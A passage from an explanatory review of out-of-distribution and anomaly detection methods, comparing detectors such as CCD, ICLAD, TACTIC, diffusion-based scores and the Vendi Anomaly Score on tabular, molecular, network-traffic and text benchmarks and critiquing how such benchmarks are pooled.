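| (2, 5) | −4.00 | 5 |

No training point has a residual above 1, so the residual detects (2, 5), which has the same energy as P. R is still detectable by its high energy. Q has a residual of zero and the lowest energy of the four points, so neither part detects it, and no sensible weighting of the two would either.

Methods that combine scores using only familiar data gave good but uneven results. ViM had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence on both sets of wildlife photographs. NNGuide did better than plain neighbour distance on average on ImageNet, but worse on textures. Combining scores can therefore worsen detection on inputs that one of the scores already handled well.

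## Comparisons on tables, molecules, network traffic and text

The columns of a table are often already meaningful measurements, such as income or heart rate, so a detector can compute distances between rows without a neural network to learn features first, as an image classifier must do from pixels. Rows also tend to describe a particular customer, patient or machine. A useful detector may have to accept a new patient with a known disease but flag a disease absent from the training data.

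### Tables with new entities

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, built a test for this situation. They call the person or thing behind a row its entity. In their main example, a marketplace sorts listings into product categories, and the entity is the seller. The test counts a listing as unfamiliar if its category is new, but not if only its seller is new. Some earlier tests on tables instead counted a new patient group as unfamiliar, so a detector that did well in those tests could do badly in this one.

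The classifiers are tabular foundation models, neural networks that developers train once and reuse on many tables. The main one, TabPFN, learned from artificial tables. It classifies a new row by reading it together with a labelled table, called the context, without changing its weights.

Wu and colleagues took 14 tables and removed from each the smallest class with at least 30 rows, which served as the unknown class. In the first version of the test, all test rows came from entities or time periods absent from the context. In the second, the familiar test rows came from a random split, so their entities also appeared in the context. The table gives the average AUROC for both versions and the lowest AUROC on any single table in the first version.

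| Score | New entities | Random split | Worst table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.566 | 0.676 | 0.131 |
| Energy | 0.580 | 0.677 | 0.126 |
| Neighbour distance, table columns | 0.742 | 0.786 | 0.485 |
| Neighbour distance, TabPFN features | 0.675 | 0.838 | 0.187 |
| Mahalanobis, table columns | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.465 |
| Mahalanobis, TabPFN features | 0.736 | 0.856 | 0.506 |
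| Local outlier factor | 0.665 | 0.740 | 0.313 |
| Isolation forest | 0.705 | 0.713 | 0.414 |
| One-class SVM | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.455 |
| CCD | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.488 |

With new entities, all the classical detectors beat softmax confidence by about 0.1 or more, a much clearer result than on images. Entropy performed almost identically to softmax confidence. The isolation forest and the one-class SVM, which did badly in most of the image tests, came close to neighbour distance.

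Neighbour distance worked better on TabPFN's features when the split put familiar entities in the test set, but better on the original columns when the test entities were new. A developer who tested only on a random split would therefore have picked the wrong features for new entities.

Wu and colleagues explain part of the problem with a simplified model of how such a network predicts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\alpha \pi_y + \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \beta(d_i)}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(d_i)}$$

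Here $d_i$ is the distance from $x$ to row $i$ of the context, and $\beta$ is a function that falls towards zero as the distance grows. The prior probability of class $y$ is $\pi_y$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of that prior. Far from the context, the sums approach zero and the prediction approaches $\pi_y$. By contrast, the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues studied become more confident far from the data.

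In the worked example, with equal priors, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta(d) = e^{-d^2}$, class B's probability is 0.85 for P and 0.50 for both Q and R, so confidence now flags Q. Suppose a new seller's listings all have a second coordinate three units higher than usual. A typical class B listing from this seller would be at (2, 3), where class B's probability is only 0.51. The first member of a new class at the same point would get the same probability and the same distance, so neither score can separate the two cases.

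On a table of recorded gestures, TabPFN's median confidence was 0.98 for familiar entities, 0.51 for new entities of known classes and 0.76 for the unknown class. Confidence therefore tended to rank new entities of known classes as more unfamiliar than the unknown class. On three other tables, confidence rose with distance from the context, which contradicts the simplified model. Softmax confidence had an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.24 on these four tables, while neighbour distance had an AUROC above 0.8 on three of them.

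Softmax confidence may degrade less in classifiers trained separately on each table. When Wu and colleagues replaced familiar entities with new ones, its AUROC fell by 0.085 to 0.092 for three tabular foundation models, but by only 0.051 for CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and 0.021 for TabM, an ordinary neural network. The poor results for confidence therefore partly reflect a weakness of models that predict from a context.

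Their own detector, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), estimates how new entities normally score. It removes one group of entities from the context and scores their rows using the rest, so that the removed rows act as new entities from known classes. Repeating this for every group gives a reference distribution for the confidence and for three distances. The final score is

$$s(x) = \frac{v(x) + a\,u(x)}{1 + a}$$

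where $v$ combines the distances and $u$ measures lack of confidence, both relative to the reference rows. The weight $a$ is the share of removed rows that the model still classifies with a confidence above 0.9. If half of them pass, confidence gets a third of the total weight. Distances that consistently rank the removed entities as more unfamiliar, or less, also count for less.

Although confidence did poorly alone, leaving it out of this combination lowered the average AUROC from 0.818 to 0.784. CCD's lead over neighbour distance was statistically significant, but its lead over Mahalanobis distance on TabPFN's features fell just short of significance, with only 14 tables to compare. The result also depends on which class is unknown. With the second-smallest class held out, CCD's AUROC fell to 0.689, compared with 0.641 for tuned neighbour distance. The method also requires information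 on which rows belong to the same entity or period.

### Anomaly detectors that read a whole table

Two other 2026 studies train similar networks to detect anomalies directly. Both compare their networks only with other anomaly detectors, not with softmax confidence or entropy. They also show how the ranking of the classical detectors changes when the training data contain anomalies.

In *ICLAD*, Wei and Armanfard (2026) trained a network on artificial tables, some clean and some with up to 40% anomalies. They tested it on the 57 datasets of ADBench, a standard anomaly detection collection. With clean training data, the network's AUROC averaged 0.840, statistically indistinguishable from that of a variant of neighbour distance. With contaminated training data, the network's average fell to 0.752. The neighbour method performed much worse than before, while the isolation forest now matched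 the network.

This fits how the two detectors work. A neighbour detector gives lower anomaly scores to test inputs that resemble a stored anomaly, while an isolation forest's small subsamples leave fewer anomalies in each group. Stored anomalies were also likely in this test because Wei and Armanfard drew the training set at random, with replacement, from the table they also used for testing. An anomaly could therefore be its own nearest neighbour.

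The artificial training tables also mattered. A version of ICLAD trained only on clean tables did just as well on clean data, but its AUROC on contaminated data was 0.683 instead of 0.752. Labels helped even more, and once 5% of the anomalies in a training set were labeled, nearly all the methods designed to use such labels beat ICLAD, which had none.

*TACTIC for Navigating the Unknown* (Marszałek, Kuśmierczyk and Śmieja, 2026) tested a network on 38 ADBench tables with at most 50 columns. The network's average AUROC was 0.904 with clean data and 0.806 with contaminated data, in both cases the highest of the methods tested. The two studies' AUROCs are not comparable because the studies used different selections of tables and prepared them differently.

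TACTIC outputs the probability that a row is an anomaly, so it has a natural cut-off. Its lead was larger in F1 score, which depends on a cut-off, than in AUROC. For artificial anomalies scattered across the data's whole range, most methods had a nearly perfect AUROC, but only TACTIC also had a high F1 score. The other methods therefore ranked these anomalies well and lost mainly because of their cut-offs, which a developer could have reset using held-out data.

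The artificial tests also favour TACTIC because part of its training data came from the same kinds of generator. For both training and testing, Marszałek and colleagues drew normal points from several Gaussian clusters. They made "local" anomalies by multiplying a cluster's covariance by five, and "cluster" anomalies by multiplying its mean by five. The results on real tables are better evidence of how the network handles anomalies that its developers did not design.

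### Protein families absent from training

Some networks predict a number instead of a class, so they have no softmax confidence or entropy. GEMS, for example, predicts how strongly a small molecule (a ligand) binds to a protein. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*, Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues (2025) trained GEMS on 10,510 protein–ligand complexes and held out seven protein families as unfamiliar data. An eighth test set, the CASF-2016 benchmark, covers 57 families and is closer to the training data.

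They compared three kinds of detector:

- For the classical approach, they averaged GEMS's internal vectors over several random passes. They then fitted Mahalanobis distance, neighbour distance, the local outlier factor, an isolation forest and a one-class SVM to the results for familiar complexes.
- For uncertainty, they used Rate-In, a form of Monte Carlo dropout. It adjusts the dropout rate in each layer to limit the loss of information, then measures how much 30 predictions vary. The score also counts how much the rates differ between layers and how hard they were to find.
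- Their own detector uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic complexes. It follows each complex along the reverse path to noise and computes a likelihood and 18 other statistics, such as how direct the path is.

For the classical approach, Graber and colleagues report only the AUROC of the best of the five detectors on each test set.

| Unfamiliar data | Best classical detector | Rate-In | Diffusion detector |
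|---|---|---|---|
| CASF-2016 | 0.554 | 0.444 | 0.708 |
| Serine/threonine kinases | 0.804 | 0.581 | 0.842 |
| Urokinase-type activators | 0.928 | 0.664 | 0.888 |
| Oestrogen receptors | 0.721 | 0.541 | 0.754 |
| HSP82 chaperones | 0.659 | 0.439 | 0.939 |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 0.728 | 0.337 | 0.951 |
| Transporter proteins | 0.919 | 0.741 | 0.639 |
| HIV proteases | 0.922 | 0.859 | 0.963 |
| Average | 0.779 | 0.576 | 0.836 |

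The best classical detector beat dropout on all eight sets, but the comparison favours the classical detectors because Graber and colleagues picked the one with the highest AUROC on each set after seeing the results. A developer would have to choose one in advance. Picking the best afterwards raises the AUROC even if every detector scores inputs at random. On a test with 285 complexes of each kind, the best of five independent random detectors would have an average AUROC of about 0.53, so the 0.554 on CASF-2016 is weak evidence that the classical detector works there.

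Luck of this size can't explain the gaps of about 0.2 or more on most of the protein families. But the five detectors may also differ greatly in quality, and a different one may be best on each family. The results therefore show that GEMS's features contain information that Rate-In missed, but not which classical detector would reliably find it. The comparison also uses only one dropout score, whose extra terms could have made it worse than the plain variance of the predictions.

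The diffusion detector had its own advantage. Its final step fits one density to familiar complexes and another to complexes from the same unfamiliar family as those in the test, although Graber and colleagues describe the detector as unsupervised. The classical detectors used unfamiliar examples only to set a cut-off, which doesn't affect the AUROC.

Without those examples, the diffusion model's likelihood failed on the carbonic anhydrases, giving them higher values than its training data. Graber and colleagues attribute this to the proteins' small, simple ligands, since generative models tend to give simple inputs high likelihoods even when those inputs are unlike the training data.

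They also checked whether likelihood predicts GEMS's errors, which is closer to what Jaeger and colleagues think such scores should do. Across eight datasets, those with a higher median likelihood tended to have a lower average error (correlation −0.88). However, this calculation left out the carbonic anhydrases, the one family for which the likelihood was known to be misleading.

Even with the labelled examples, the cut-off was not always good. On the oestrogen receptors, the best classical detector caught 37% of the unfamiliar complexes and wrongly flagged 20% of the familiar ones. On the transporter proteins, it caught 72% and wrongly flagged 7%.

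### Network traffic

Network intrusion resembles the marketplace problem, with attack types as classes and devices as entities. A detector should flag a new kind of attack but not a new laptop. N-BaIoT, a collection of traffic from infected household devices, met Wu and colleagues' selection rules, but they left it out because it has about seven million rows.

Marszałek and colleagues used http and smtp, two sets of network connections in ADBench. Each has only three columns, and attacks are rare.

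| Dataset | Connections | Attacks | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| http | 567,498 | 2,211 | 0.39% |
| smtp | 95,156 | 30 | 0.03% |

A 5% false-alarm rate on smtp would produce about 4,760 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 30 attacks, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't measure this proportion, as the base-rate example in the opening section showed.

The AUROC is also unreliable when a table contains few attacks. Marszałek and colleagues reduced large tables to random samples of 10,000 rows, which would leave about three of the 30 attacks in smtp. If one of those three moved from the top of the ranking to the middle, the AUROC would fall by about 0.17. Wei and Armanfard allowed up to 100,000 rows, enough to keep all of smtp.

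These tests can't show whether a detector would beat a classifier's confidence on a new attack type, because they include no classifier and treat all attacks as one group. Some larger intrusion datasets, such as UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, come with results for each kind of attack, so readers can check whether a detector with a good average always misses one type. But Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, object that evaluations on such data still give too little attention to analysts' workload and the consequences of false alarms.

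Network intrusion can be grouped with financial fraud because in both someone is trying to hide the anomaly. Such an anomaly looks normal on its own and may stand out only when compared with its close neighbours. This favours local methods, such as the local outlier factor, over methods that flag points far from everything else. An attacker who knows how a score is computed can also optimise an input to evade it, which can defeat both a classifier's uncertainty score and a separate detector.

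### Text

A language model can turn a text into a vector, so any of the classical detectors can be applied to text. *Vendi Anomaly Scores for Efficient and Accurate Anomaly Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compared 12 anomaly detectors on vectors from two such models, BERT and RoBERTa. The detectors had no clean training set, so they had to find the anomalies within the collection they were given.

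Their own method, the Vendi Anomaly Score (VAS), measures how much the variety of a collection changes when one text is removed. It first scales every vector to length 1 and averages the products $xx^\top$ over all texts to get a matrix $\rho$, which describes how the collection spreads over different directions. For $q \ne 1$, the score of a text is approximately

$$\frac{q}{(1-q)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\rho^q)} \; x^\top \rho^{\,q-1} x$$

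Suppose 90% of the texts point in one direction and the other 10% point at right angles to it. Pasarkar and Dieng's rule for choosing $q$ gives 0.2, and each text in the smaller group then scores about 5.8 times as high as one in the larger group. As $q$ approaches zero, the ratio rises to 9 and VAS ranks the texts in the same order as Mahalanobis distance from the origin. VAS is therefore closely related to Mahalanobis distance but puts less weight on rare directions.

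The next table gives the AUROC of VAS and four older kinds of detector. The "fitted distribution" column refers to a Mahalanobis-type distance.

| Texts | Language model | Neighbour distance | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest | Fitted distribution | VAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | BERT | 0.565 | 0.607 | 0.555 | 0.603 | 0.626 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RoBERTa | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.643 | 0.716 | 0.749 |
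| AG News | BERT | 0.610 | 0.725 | 0.583 | 0.650 | 0.676 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 0.850 | 0.719 | 0.677 | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| Amazon reviews | BERT | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.558 | 0.604 | 0.608 |
| Amazon reviews | RoBERTa | 0.551 | 0.548 | 0.509 | 0.530 | 0.544 |
| IMDb reviews | BERT | 0.517 | 0.505 | 0.488 | 0.515 | 0.502 |
| IMDb reviews | RoBERTa | 0.529 | 0.532 | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.530 |
| Yelp reviews | BERT | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.603 | 0.676 | 0.679 |
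| Yelp reviews | RoBERTa | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.531 | 0.575 | 0.566 |

Switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised the AUROC of neighbour distance on AG News from 0.610 to 0.850 but lowered it on Yelp from 0.672 to 0.594. The isolation forest was the weakest of the five methods in every row, as it often was on images. The other four were close together on average, and their order changed from one dataset to the next. For example, the local outlier factor ranked first on AG News and fourth on Yelp with BERT, but fourth on AG News and second on Yelp with RoBERTa.

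The kind of anomaly probably also matters. 20 Newsgroups and AG News sort texts by topic, while the other three collections contain reviews, which researchers usually label by the writer's opinion. A negative film review shares most of its vocabulary with a positive one, so their vectors may be close together. This would explain why all 12 detectors performed near chance on IMDb.

VAS had the best average rank over 148 datasets of text and image vectors, and Pasarkar and Dieng report extremely small p-values for its lead. But the p-values overstate the evidence, because the datasets come from only ten original collections and four networks and so are not independent.

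None of the 12 detectors uses a language model's token probabilities or their entropy, so the test doesn't show how these would compare with distances. In principle, they measure something different from distances. Token probabilities depend on wording, so a plainly worded sentence about a new topic can be easier to predict word by word than an oddly worded one about a familiar topic.

### Benchmarks that pool unlike problems

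Röchner and colleagues argue that averages over large collections such as ADBench hide differences of this kind. To show this, they invented a deliberately trivial detector. Its unfamiliarity score for a row is the share of the row's values that fall outside the range between the 5% and 95% quantiles of their column in the training data.

In the worked example, the ranges are −2.55 to 2.55 for the first coordinate and −1 to 1 for the second. P and R both score 0, and Q scores 0.5, the same as the training point (3, 0). The rule can't detect anything in the gap between the classes, and it gives the same score to slightly extreme and hugely extreme values.

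With clean training data and standard settings, this rule still had the second-best average rank of five methods on ADBench. It was behind DTE, which uses a diffusion model, and slightly ahead of the one-class SVM and two neural detectors, Deep SVDD and GOAD. The differences between the rule and the other four methods were not statistically significant. This shows that a high average rank on ADBench is weak evidence that a detector can handle difficult anomalies, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

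Averaging results across types of anomaly can make very different detectors look alike. Suppose one detector has an AUROC of 0.95 on anomalies far from all the data and 0.60 on anomalies close to a dense cluster, while another has 0.80 and 0.75. Both average 0.775, although each is better on one type of anomaly. In ADBench's results, the local outlier factor ranks low overall but beats the other algorithms on local anomalies.

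Data preparation can also affect a ranking. Marszałek and colleagues scaled every column to run from −1 to 1. If Q were in the worked example's training set, this scaling would shrink distances along the first coordinate to about 15% of the original and leave the second coordinate unchanged. R would then be 0.15 units from its nearest neighbour. The scaling would change the neighbour-distance results but not the isolation forest results, because the forest's random splits depend only on relative positions within a column.

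Röchner and colleagues propose grouping applications by the properties that affect the choice of method, such as the type of data, the kind and proportion of anomalies, the time available and the consequences of errors. Researchers would then compare detectors within each group. Fraud and network intrusion would be in the same group despite their different subjects. A search for new phenomena in astronomy would be in another, because it can run slowly and should find many different kinds of anomaly.

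Developers often don't know what kind of anomaly to expect, but they can choose a benchmark that matches what they do know, including whether their training data are clean, whether new entities will appear and how many false alarms they can investigate.
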